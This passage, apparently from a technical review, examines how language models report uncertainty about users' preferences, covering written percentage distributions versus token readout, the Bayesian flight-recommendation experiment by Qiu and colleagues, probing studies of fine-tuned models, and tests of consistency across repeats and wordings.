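A model that always gives the same answer when asked to pick one option can still include many options in a written distribution. In a pilot with Llama 3.3 70B, Huang and colleagues asked the model 300 times to name one destination for a traveller from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, it named Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1, it named O'Hare in 97% of cases and Midway, Chicago's other airport, in the rest. When they asked for distributions instead, 20 answers at the lower temperature covered 35 airports in total, and the top five together had only 58% of the probability.

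They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=H(m)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

$H$ is the entropy, with logarithms to base 2. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. At the lower temperature it was 0.64. One of the two distributions puts all its probability on O'Hare, so the divergence depends only on the probability of O'Hare in the other, and 0.64 corresponds to about 18%.

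The low temperature explains little of this. At a temperature of 1, where the draws follow the model's own probabilities, the divergence was still 0.61.

A model's repeated ratings can vary less than its written distribution because the two requests have different best answers. O'Hare can be the best single guess for a traveller from Indianapolis even if only 18% of trips go there. If asked 300 times, a model that always gives its best guess will name O'Hare every time, but a distribution has to include the other destinations. Similarly, a model might rate a user's price preference as 1 every time and still give that rating a probability of only 70%.

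The written spread may still be wrong. When asked for travel plans and their probabilities, the model may spread its numbers across several airports simply because such answers rarely put one airport at 100%.

*Verbalized Sampling* uses the same effect to get more varied text. In its example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time, but it writes five different jokes when asked once for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, this kind of request produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from a direct request.

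The paper traces the lack of variety to post-training. Developers often train assistants on people's judgments of which answer is better, and people tend to favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters found the more typical answer more helpful on average. If several answers are equally good, the paper's model of training predicts that

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

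Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before post-training, $\alpha$ is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With $\gamma=5$, four equally good answers that start with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% end up with about 79, 19, 2 and 0%. According to the paper, asking for a whole distribution avoids some of this sharpening because the most typical reply to that request is a varied list.

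If this carries over to preferences, post-training might push a model towards the most typical rating, such as 1 for price, and asking for percentages might restore some of the lost spread. However, that spread would come from the variety in the text the model learned from, which reflects how much travellers differ and isn't the same as uncertainty about one traveller.

### What the percentage is about

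Suppose a model writes 70% for "strongly prefers a cheaper flight". The 70% could mean that this user has one fixed preference, and that there is a 70% chance it is this one, given the model's evidence. It could also mean that 70% of similar users have this preference, or that this user strongly prefers a cheaper flight on 70% of trips and cares less about price on the others.

The user in Qiu and colleagues' study mentions having fixed preferences, which should exclude the last reading. Huang and colleagues' prompt allows more readings. They ask the traveller, "What are your travel plans and their probabilities?", for the next twelve months. A 15% for Chicago might be the share of this traveller's trips that go there, the chance that a traveller of this age and education picks it for a single trip, or the chance of going there at least once in the year. The chances of visiting each city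 at least once needn't sum to 1, since a person can visit several, so this reading could account for some of the totals above 1.

The wording of the question can make clear which reading is meant. The table below gives example wordings, and its last column describes what should happen to a sensible answer as the model sees more of the user's choices.

| Meaning of 70% | Possible wording | With more choices by this user |
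|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about this user | "I have one fixed preference about price. How likely is it that each point describes it?" | One point approaches 100% |
| Share of similar users | "Out of 100 travellers of my age and income, how many would choose each point?" | Little change |
| Variation in this user's wishes | "On how many of my next 100 trips will each point describe what I want?" | Settles at the user's actual mix |

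If the group in the middle row consists of travellers who made exactly the same choices as this user, its shares are also the best estimate for this user, so the first two questions have the same answer.

The prompts for factual questions in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) show how much a phrase can change the probability a model should give. One prompt has the model estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. Another has it estimate how likely the answer is to come up as a response to the question. A popular misconception could warrant a low probability under the first wording and a high one under the second, although the second prompt adds that correct answers should generally get higher probabilities.

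A third prompt asks the model to bet by stating the most it would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if a given answer is correct. The idea comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined a probability as a fair betting price. The prices of all the tickets must sum to $1, because someone who pays $1.20 for five tickets, of which exactly one will return $1, loses 20 cents whatever happens.

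Another advantage of a bet is that the question writer has to specify what would settle it, making clear which event the model's percentage describes. For the price question, the ticket could pay out if the user, when asked directly, chooses "strongly prefer a cheaper flight", or if the user's next booking is the cheapest one on offer.

### Weighting the digits

A written 70 doesn't show how close the model came to writing 60. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, recover some of this information by averaging over the digits that the model might have written:

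$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_1=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_2=d)$$

Here $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. Suppose the tens digit is 7 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.4 and 8 with probability 0.1, and the units digit is 0 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. The first sum is 67 and the second is 1, so the weighted figure is 68, whereas the most likely digits give 70.

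The method was tested on models that sort short texts into categories and give a confidence value for each answer. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, Qwen3 32B gave only eight different confidence values across the whole set, and more than half of its answers had a value of 95%. Weighting increased the number of different values to 630.

The extra values help set a threshold. Suppose the answers a system passes on must be at least 98% accurate overall, and the rest go to a person. With the written numbers, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, just short of the target, and the next possible threshold set aside 39.7%. With the weighted numbers, setting aside 28.1% was enough to reach the target.

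The method improved the ranking of answers by confidence more than it improved the stated confidence values. Across four tasks, the average accuracy over all possible thresholds rose from 71.3% to 73.6%, but the gap between stated confidence and accuracy hardly changed (23.5 points before and 23.4 after).

This method works only if the model writes each digit as a separate token and the interface returns token probabilities. It is also approximate, because the probabilities for the units digit apply only when it follows the tens digit that the software picked. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this because the tens digit matters far more.

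The approximation is worse for a distribution because the later percentages depend on the first one the software picked. If weighting turns a 70 into a 68, the other four still fit a 70, and the total is no longer 100. The last number may have no alternatives to weight if the first four determine it. Averaging several complete written distributions avoids this problem, because the numbers in each one were written to fit together, but it requires more calls.

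Token probabilities can also change a great deal with the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five open-weight models' answers to factual questions fixed and changed only the text before them. The answers' average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure. A percentage weighted by token probabilities therefore depends on the prompt, as a written percentage does.

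### Ranges instead of single percentages

Suppose that, for each of two users, a model writes 50% next to "strongly prefers a cheaper flight". It has seen one choice by the first user and forty by the second, who always takes the cheapest flight on holiday and ignores the price on work trips. If the percentage describes the next trip, 50% may be reasonable for both. However, another choice could completely change the figure for the first user, though probably not for the second.

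Yang and colleagues capture this difference by asking the model for a lower and an upper probability for each option, meaning the smallest that is plausible and the largest that is defensible. The range for an option might be 10 to 90% for the first user and 45 to 55% for the second. They summarise the doubt in one number by subtracting the sum of the lower probabilities from 1. If the lower probabilities for the five points are 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0%, the result is 0.80. If they are 45, 10, 25, 5 and 0%, it is 0.15.

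They first tried this on a puzzle in which GPT-5 mini had to infer from examples how a hidden rule scrambles words. They also put random letters of the example answers in lower case, so that several spellings were equally acceptable however well the model knew the rule. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed, while the uncertainty implied by its ordinary confidence figure stayed high. With more random lower-case letters, that uncertainty rose and the ranges hardly changed. The width of the ranges therefore mostly reflected how much the model had yet to learn about the rule.

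On real questions with one correct answer, the gain depended on the model. The experimenters measured how often a model expressed less doubt about a correct answer than about a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ranges instead of ordinary confidence raised this figure by 4 to 5 points on all three question sets, for example from 73% to 79% on one set. For GPT-5, the differences were between about −0.4 and 1.3 points, too small to mean much with 200 questions per set.

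A user's past choices resemble the examples in the puzzle, so a model's ranges should narrow as it sees more of them. But Yang and colleagues didn't test preferences, and five ranges require the model to write ten numbers, each subject to the same bias towards round values. A model could easily learn to write "plus or minus 10" around everything, which would look like a measured amount of doubt but would be the same whether the user had one recorded choice or forty.

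## The flight recommendation experiment

Checking a model's answer about a user's preference requires knowing what the user really prefers. Qiu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, January 2026) therefore simulated the users as small programs whose preferences the experimenters set. This let them calculate what an ideal assistant should believe after each choice, and how far a language model falls short.

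### How a simulated user chooses

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The experimenters convert each feature to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is the earliest, shortest or cheapest value and 1 is the latest, longest or most expensive. The number of stops has three possible values, and each of the other features has eleven.

A user has a weight for each feature: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The weights match the five points of the rating question. A weight of −1 is a rating of 1, 0 is a rating of 3, and 1 is a rating of 5. The user gives each flight $o$ a score, called its reward,

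$$r(o;\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\theta_j\,\phi_j(o)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight for feature $j$ and $\phi_j(o)$ is the flight's value on that feature. The user then picks the flight with the highest score. Five possible weights for four features make 625 combinations, and dropping the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 624.

A weight has meaning only relative to the user's other weights. As Qiu and colleagues note, a user with −1 for every feature makes the same choices as one with −0.5 for every feature. Doubling the weights of any user whose weights are all 0, 0.5 or −0.5 gives another user who makes the same choices, so the 624 users include 80 such pairs. If one of these 160 users likes low prices, an assistant can't tell from any number of choices whether the right rating is 1 or 2. An ideal assistant would eventually assign 50% to each, and a single rating would be right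 only half the time.

Each conversation lasts five rounds. In each round, the model is given three flights, recommends one and is then told which one the user wanted. After every round, the experimenters test the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it whether it was right. These tests and the questions about preferences branch off from the main conversation, so later rounds don't include them.

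### The ideal assistant

The Bayesian assistant is an ordinary program that keeps a probability for each of the 624 users. It starts with equal probabilities and updates them after every choice with Bayes' rule:

$$q_{i+1}(\theta)=\frac{p(o^*\mid\theta,\mathcal{O})\,q_i(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(o^*\mid\theta',\mathcal{O})\,q_i(\theta')}$$

Here $q_i(\theta)$ is the probability of user $\theta$ after $i$ rounds, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of three flights, and $o^*$ is the flight the user chose. The term $p(o^*\mid\theta,\mathcal{O})$ is 1 if user $\theta$ would have chosen that flight and 0 if not. The assistant therefore rules out every user who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

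In one conversation, the user turned down the $370 flight for the $730 one. The experiment's examples have times from 6 am to 10 pm, durations from 30 minutes to 20 hours and prices from $100 to $1,000. If we treat each value as an evenly spaced point in its range and leave out ties, 149 of the 624 users would have made this choice. Of those 149, about 13% have a price rating of 1, 17% a 2, 21% a 3, 24% a 4 and 24% a 5. The choice is therefore mild evidence that the user doesn't mind paying more. An assistant could assign 70% to a strong preference for cheap flights, as the printed example answer does, only if it had already given that preference a high probability before the choice.

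The Bayesian assistant averages the remaining users' weights, counting each user in proportion to its probability, and recommends the flight that scores highest under the averaged weights.

### From percentages to a flight

A language model doesn't give a probability for each of the 624 users. It answers a separate question about each feature, and Qiu and colleagues multiply the four answers:

$$q(\theta)\approx q_1(\theta_1)\,q_2(\theta_2)\,q_3(\theta_3)\,q_4(\theta_4)$$

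Multiplying the four probabilities assumes that the preferences are independent, meaning that learning about one wouldn't change the probabilities for another. After the user chooses a flight, they usually aren't independent. A user who cares only about low fares would have taken the $370 flight, so the choice rules this user out. Yet each of this user's four ratings is still possible on its own, so multiplying their probabilities gives this user a nonzero probability. All the remaining users who strongly prefer cheap flights also like late departures or strongly dislike stops, and four separate answers can't represent that link. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption strong and warn that the product may not give a complete picture of the model's beliefs.

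For picking a flight, though, the assumption turns out to be harmless. Because the score is a sum over features, its expected value depends only on the mean weight for each feature:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(o)]=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\bar\theta_j\,\phi_j(o)$$

This formula uses only the mean of each distribution, so it ignores the distribution's shape and any links between preferences. Certainty that the user is indifferent therefore leads to the same flights as complete uncertainty, because the mean weight is 0 in both cases. Uncertainty affects the recommendation only when it moves the mean, usually towards 0.

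This can still be enough to change the recommendation. Suppose a model answers 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0% for price, and 40, 25, 25, 10 and 0% for duration. The most likely rating is 1 for both. The mean weight for price is

$$0.70(-1)+0.10(-0.5)+0.15(0)+0.05(0.5)+0(1)=-0.725$$

and the same calculation for duration gives −0.475. The user has to choose between two flights that differ only in these features. Flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, or about $280 and 18 hours. Flight B has a price of 0.7 and a duration of 0.3, or about $730 and a little over six hours.

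| Belief used | Price weight | Duration weight | Score of A | Score of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely ratings | −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −1.0 | B |
| Distributions | −0.725 | −0.475 | −0.573 | −0.650 | A |

Flight A is better by 0.5 on price and worse by 0.6 on duration, so it is the better choice if price has more than 1.2 times the weight of duration. Price and duration are both rated 1, which gives them equal weight. The distributions give price about 1.5 times the weight of duration, because they assign a higher probability to the user wanting a low fare than to the user wanting a short flight.

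Across all 25 combinations of the two preferences, however, B is slightly more likely to be the user's favourite, with a probability of 48.75% against 47.5% for A. The two tie in the remaining cases. A has the higher expected score because the users who prefer it do so by a larger margin on average. The experiment counts how often a recommendation matches the user's choice, and recommending the flight with the highest expected score doesn't quite maximise that. A program that always picked the flight most likely to be the user's favourite would do at least as well on average as the Bayesian assistant, which Qiu and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

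### What the models recommended and what they reported

The direct choice, the flight a model names when asked for a recommendation, was often wrong. The table shows how often it matched the user's choice on new flights. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
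| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The results in the row for people come from 720 participants who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. The best model did no better after five rounds than the Bayesian assistant did after one.

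Qiu and colleagues then asked the models about the user's preferences and used the Bayesian assistant's averaging rule to select a flight based on the answers. These belief-based choices were more accurate than the models' direct choices. The two kinds of choice agreed less than half the time, and two unrelated ways of choosing among three flights would agree about a third of the time.

The difference arises partly because the models didn't use everything they had inferred about the user, but recommending a flight directly is also a harder task. A model has to infer four preferences and then weigh them against each other for three flights. For a belief-based choice, it only has to infer the preferences, one at a time, and an outside program does the weighing without error.

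A further test on Gemma 2 9B suggests the weighing is a large part of the problem. When Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian assistant's percentages into the conversation, so that the model no longer had to infer the user's preferences, its direct choices hardly improved. Giving the model its own percentages didn't help its direct choices either, but it made its belief-based choices more accurate. Qiu and colleagues add that other ways of presenting the preferences may work better.

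They also tried asking Gemma to reason step by step, showing it the features as plain numbers, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds. None of this made much difference, and 30 rounds gave slightly worse results than five.

People had a similar problem. After each round, the participants also filled in a questionnaire about the user's preferences, and the flights they chose often conflicted with their answers. Choices computed from those answers became more accurate with every round, but the participants' own choices didn't always improve.

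### Token readout against written percentages

Only Gemma 2 9B had its beliefs measured by both token readout and written percentages, so its results are the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two formats on a user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues report that the token readout was closer to the true distribution than the written percentages.

They plot the accuracy of the flights computed from each format after five rounds. Since that computation uses only the mean weights, the token readout must have had more useful means. Its spread could have been far too narrow or too wide without affecting the flights, so we can't tell from this test which format better expresses how uncertain the model should be.

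Both formats give five percentages, so the experiment also doesn't compare a rating with a distribution, although one format starts from the rating question. The experimenters didn't report the results of keeping only the most likely digit for each feature, which they could have calculated from the token probabilities they already had. Keeping only that digit would have changed the recommendation in the example with flights A and B, but how often it would do so over the 100 test sets is unknown.

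The comparison used one 9-billion-parameter model, released in 2024. Writing five sensible percentages is probably harder for a small model than choosing a digit, so a larger or newer model might narrow the gap or reverse it.

The two formats also make it harder to compare the models' starting assumptions. Before the user had made any choices, Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro what the user preferred. Gemma put a high probability on "no strong preference" for every feature except the number of stops, where it moderately favoured fewer. Gemini's probabilities were more spread out and leaned towards cheap, short and early flights.

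Gemma's percentages came from token readout and Gemini's were written, so the apparent difference between the two models may be due to the method. In the airport study by Huang and colleagues, the same model looked far more certain when it picked one destination than when it wrote a distribution, so Gemma might have written a much flatter distribution if asked for one. The concentration on 3 is also hard to interpret, because before the first choice a 3 may mean "can't tell".

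Being more accurate than the written percentages was not difficult. An example prompt in the paper shows a belief about departure time before and after one choice. At first, 97.6% is on "no strong preference". The user then chooses a 2 pm flight, the earliest of the three, and 93.2% moves to a preference for later departures. These figures are probably the model's own, since the Bayesian assistant would start with about 20% on each point. If so, the model shifted nearly all the probability in the wrong direction after a single choice.

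A more systematic test measured how much each choice should teach an assistant. It used the increase in the log probability of the true user:

$$g=\log q(\theta^*\mid\mathcal{O},o^*)-\log q(\theta^*)$$

Some sets of flights are much more informative than others. For instance, a user's choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals a lot about their view of price. With very informative sets, the Bayesian assistant became almost perfect after five rounds. Gemma's accuracy didn't depend on how informative the flights were, and the gain computed from its own reported beliefs correlated only weakly with the ideal gain.

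### When the users are people

Gemma's direct choices were much more accurate for users with common tastes. Its accuracy was around 60% for simulated users with preferences that real people had stated, compared with 37% for all 624 simulated users. Most people in the study preferred cheaper flights, so a model could do well by assuming that everyone did. With real people as users, the untrained models started out well and didn't improve over the rounds, as one would expect if they weren't learning about the individual.

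The 500 people who played users first rated their own preferences from 1 to 5 and then chose among three flights in each of five rounds. The experimenters told them to choose in line with their ratings. Even so, they chose the flight that scored highest under their own ratings in only 60% of cases.

So a model that guessed every rating correctly would still get about four in ten choices wrong under this rule. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people acting inconsistently with their stated preferences, for example because of inattention. But some of the errors may come from the scale. A person who gives both price and duration a 1 can still care more about one than the other, as the example with flights A and B shows, and the ratings can't show this. The scoring formula is also a guess about how people trade one feature against another.

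Inconsistent choices are a particular problem for the Bayesian assistant because it permanently rules out any preferences that would have led to a different choice. A single careless choice can therefore eliminate the user's true preferences. When the experimenters made simulated users choose a flight other than their favourite between 10% and 60% of the time, a version of Gemma trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant did better than the assistant.

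### Training on recommendations alone

To produce that version, Qiu and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In oracle training, the assistant in the conversations always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian training, it recommended the flights the Bayesian assistant would have chosen, including its early mistakes.

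Both kinds of training helped, but imitating the Bayesian assistant helped more. After five rounds, the direct choices were right 76% of the time for Gemma, 75% for Llama and 68% for Qwen with Bayesian training, compared with 61%, 62% and 53% with oracle training.

The example conversations contained no ratings or percentages, but Gemma and Llama still became better at reporting the user's preferences, and their reports agreed more often with their recommendations, especially after Bayesian training. This makes it more plausible that at least these two models use the same information to answer the rating question and to recommend flights.

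Qwen is the exception because its recommendations improved by 31 points, but the flights computed from its reported beliefs became no more accurate. Someone who judged the training only by the rating question would have concluded that Qwen had learned nothing about users.

In another variant, the experimenters trained Gemma directly on the ratings of the user to whom the Bayesian assistant assigned the highest probability. This improved both Gemma's reports and its recommendations, although the recommendations improved less than with training on conversations. Training on both ratings and conversations worked best and brought the accuracy of the reports and recommendations close to the Bayesian assistant's.

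### Choice, policy and belief

A model can recommend the wrong flight because its belief about the user's preferences is wrong or because it fails to use a correct belief well. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, tried to separate these two causes by reanalysing the same trained and untrained models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They distinguished the best action (the flight a model recommends), the choice policy (the probabilities it gives to all three flights) and the belief about the user's preferences. They scored a flight as correct if it matched the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, which isn't always the user's choice.

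The ideal policy gives each flight a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(o)]}$, where $\mathbb{E}[r(o)]$ is the flight's expected score. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the probability on the best flight. With $\beta=1$, the Bayesian assistant gave its preferred flight a probability of 46% on average. Gemma gave its preferred flight 74% after Bayesian training and 72% after oracle training, and a $\beta$ of about 4 fitted both versions best. Bayesian training still made Gemma's uncertainty match the ideal policy's much more closely from case to case. The entropies of the two policies had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 after oracle training.

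Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the models' beliefs with linear probes instead of asking for ratings or percentages. Linear probes are simple formulas that predict something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the text and producing an answer. The researchers trained the probes to predict the Bayesian assistant's five percentages for each feature. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. At the best layers, the error was 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained Gemma and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one. Predicting 20% for every point would give an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and the untrained Gemma stayed near that level.

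They then computed flights from the probed beliefs, much as Qiu and colleagues had done with reported beliefs. For the Bayesian-trained Gemma, this raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using most of the information the probes could find. For the oracle-trained version, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model apparently had information about the user that it wasn't using in its recommendations.

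The probes recovered beliefs from the Bayesian-trained Qwen's activations that were good enough to pick the same flight as the Bayesian assistant in 80% of cases, 7 percentage points more than the model's own recommendations. So the activations contained information about the user's preferences, even though the model's answers to the rating question hadn't improved. The probes do have an advantage, because they were trained on thousands of examples to translate activations into preferences, while the rating question relies on whatever connection the model already has between its activations and the digits 1 to 5.

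Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the model uses the beliefs found in its activations, since finding a belief there doesn't prove that it does. They partly replaced the activations with an average taken from conversations in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for long flights. They then checked whether the model changed its recommendation when the new belief implied a different flight and kept it otherwise. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%. The Bayesian-trained Gemma scored 77%, the oracle-trained one scored only slightly above 50%, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The effect was smaller in Llama and close to zero in Qwen. Qwen's beliefs may therefore be readable but have little influence on which flights it recommends, or they may be stored somewhere the edit didn't change.

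The two studies' results for the untrained Gemma seem to conflict. Qiu and colleagues got better flights from its reported beliefs than from its direct choices, so the reports must have contained some information about the user, but the probes found almost none. This is possibly because the probes read the activations while the model was working on a recommendation, whereas a question about price may prompt it to infer something from the conversation that it hadn't already inferred.

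Another experiment fits this idea, though it used the Bayesian-trained Gemma. When Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked the model from attending to anything before the latest feedback, so that it had to carry a running belief forward, its agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it attend to all the earlier choices but blocked other connections, agreement fell only to 68%. The model seems to rely more on rereading the evidence in the whole conversation than on keeping a running belief. If so, it may work out a rating when asked more than it reports a belief it has stored.

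### Inferring a type and predicting a rating

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a related gap with movie ratings. They tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the same generation as the open-weight models in the flight experiment, so neither follow-up study shows how current assistants would perform.

Samanta and colleagues grouped users of the MovieLens website into four types with different tastes and told each model the average rating that each type gave to 50 movies. They hid the titles and genres so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the movies. Each model then saw one user's ratings, one after another, and had to give the probability that the user belonged to each type, and the probability of each rating, from one to five stars, for a movie it hadn't seen the user rate. The possible answers were labelled with letters, and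 the researchers obtained the probabilities by token readout on those letters. They repeated each question with the letters reassigned and averaged the results to cancel out any tendency to favour a particular letter.

They compared each distribution with the ideal Bayesian one using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

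The table multiplies it by 100, so 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were the best at working out the user's type, but their distributions for the new rating were further from the ideal than those of the smallest models. The ideal calculation used each type's full distribution of ratings, while the models saw only averages. This difference explains why there is a gap, but not why the gap grows with model size, because every model had the same information.

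Before asking for the rating, Samanta and colleagues also tried telling each model which type it had judged most likely. This helped some models a little and others not at all. Similarly, Gemma's recommendations hardly improved when it received the right preferences in writing.

The distance grew, but the larger models' average predictions didn't necessarily get worse. If the ideal distribution for a movie is 5, 10, 25, 35 and 25%, and a model puts everything on four stars, the distance is 65, but the mean is 4.0 instead of 3.65. Such overconfidence would fit the same models' predictions of biased coin flips, where the larger ones often gave probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than the flips justified. This kind of error would have little effect on the results of the flight experiment, because a belief is scored by the flight it leads to, and the flight depends only on the means.

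## Consistency across repeats, wordings and formats

Qiu and colleagues could check a model's answers against preferences that they had set themselves. Someone who runs an assistant for real users rarely knows their true preferences, but can still check whether the model's answers agree when they repeat the question, reword it or switch to the other format.

### Repeating the question

A 1-to-5 rating passes a repeat test if the model gives the same digit when asked again. To pass with a written distribution, the model has to give five percentages similar to its earlier ones, and someone must decide how much they can differ.

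| Call | Written distribution | Most likely point | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50, 30, 15, 5, 0% | 1 | 1.75 |
| Second | 40, 35, 15, 10, 0% | 1 | 1.95 |
| Third | 35, 40, 15, 10, 0% | 2 | 2.00 |

Between the first two calls, 10% of the probability moves to other points, but the most likely rating stays at 1. Between the second and third, only 5% moves, but the most likely rating changes to 2. A rating can therefore stay the same after a larger shift and change after a smaller one. Comparing the two formats fairly requires reducing both to the same quantity, such as the most likely point.

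Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much a single written percentage varies when a model is given the same prompt again. The models estimated how likely a statement about an everyday scene was to be true, not what a user preferred. Their answers changed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3 8B, 7.7 for OLMo 2 7B and 2.3 for the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol. In a distribution over ratings, a change of two points would rarely alter which rating is most likely, but a change of ten easily could if two ratings had similar probabilities.

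For whole distributions, the best evidence comes from the airport study by Huang and colleagues, in which models wrote probabilities for a traveller's destinations. With Llama 3.3 70B, 36 of the 74 pairs of successive answers they compared had the same five most likely airports. When they pooled the answers, the top five stopped changing between the first answer and the fourteenth, depending on the departure airport.

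Less likely destinations varied more. One answer for Indianapolis named 19 airports, and 20 answers together named 32. Between the fifth and the twentieth answer, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between successive answers was about 0.06 within the top five and 0.12 to 0.13 among the rest. Part of this gap arises because Huang and colleagues rescaled each group to sum to 1, which magnifies small changes in small probabilities. But the less likely airports held 37% to 40% of the total probability, so they weren't negligible.

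If the pattern carries over to five ratings, a few repeats should be enough to find the most likely rating, but estimating a probability of 5% or 0% at the far end of the scale would take more. Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Llama's 20 answers for Indianapolis still covered 27 airports, which Huang and colleagues attribute to tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

### Steady models that disagree

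Huang and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on 20 types of traveller. The divergence between sizes ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. (They used natural logarithms here, so the maximum is 0.69.) Changes to the prompt had smaller effects, ranging from 0.13 (adding the traveller's age and education) to 0.33 (changing the age). They conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt.

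That conclusion needs some qualification, because the gap between the two larger models was 0.36, with a margin of error that overlaps those of the largest prompt effects. The 8B model's answers to the same prompt also diverged from each other by 0.48 on average. The comparison across traveller types seems to use one answer per type, so much of the 8B model's distance from the others may be noise. When each model gave 20 answers for a single type of traveller leaving Indianapolis, the divergences were only 0.17 to 0.33 between Llama sizes and 0.14 to 0.28 between sizes of Qwen and Mistral models.

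The two larger Llama models' own answers differed by only about 0.15 to 0.17 from one call to the next, but the two models gave the same top destination for just 30% of the traveller types. They can't both be right about the other 70%, so at least one gives fairly stable wrong answers. Consistency across repeats is therefore not evidence of accuracy. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the answers with real travel, so we don't know which model is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

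### Rewording and reordering

A simple way to test wording on the price question is to reverse the scale, so that 1 means a strong preference for expensive flights. A rating of 2 should then become a 4, and a distribution of 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0% should become 0, 5, 15, 10 and 70%.

A distribution can also be checked for consistency in ways that hardly apply to a rating. If the model gives 70% to "strongly prefers cheaper" and 10% to "prefers cheaper", it should answer 80% when asked how likely the user is to prefer cheaper flights at all. If it gives a rating of 1, it only has to answer "yes" when asked whether the user prefers cheaper flights. Because percentages can fail in more ways, a larger number of failures doesn't make them the worse format.

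Huang and colleagues shuffled their list of airports into 15 different orders and, separately, wrote five versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The number of destinations, the highest probability and the top five's share of the total varied by roughly 9% to 15% of their averages. These figures describe the shape of a distribution, which can stay the same even if the favoured airports change. Across the 15 shuffled lists, Chicago O'Hare was in the top five every time, but Denver was there only 10 times.

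Some changes of wording should change the answer. Jhang gave models a new piece of information about a scene, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the effect of the information by 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 model set-ups, which is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence. But it also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction in the seven set-ups for which Jhang reports this, and that is harder to justify.

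### Judgments that should add up

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers about a user's preferences were logically consistent with each other. The models read a short description of what someone wants, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", and then answered questions about flights, apartments or hotels. The answers were dollar amounts, so this isn't a direct test of ratings or distributions, but the task is close to that of an assistant that infers what a particular person wants.

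One type of question asked for the most that the user would pay for an item. The other presented two priced offers and asked how much the second offer's price would have to change for the user to find both equally good. If a user's benefit from an offer is the item's value minus its price, the two types of answer must satisfy

$$d(A,B)=(v_B-p_B)-(v_A-p_A)$$

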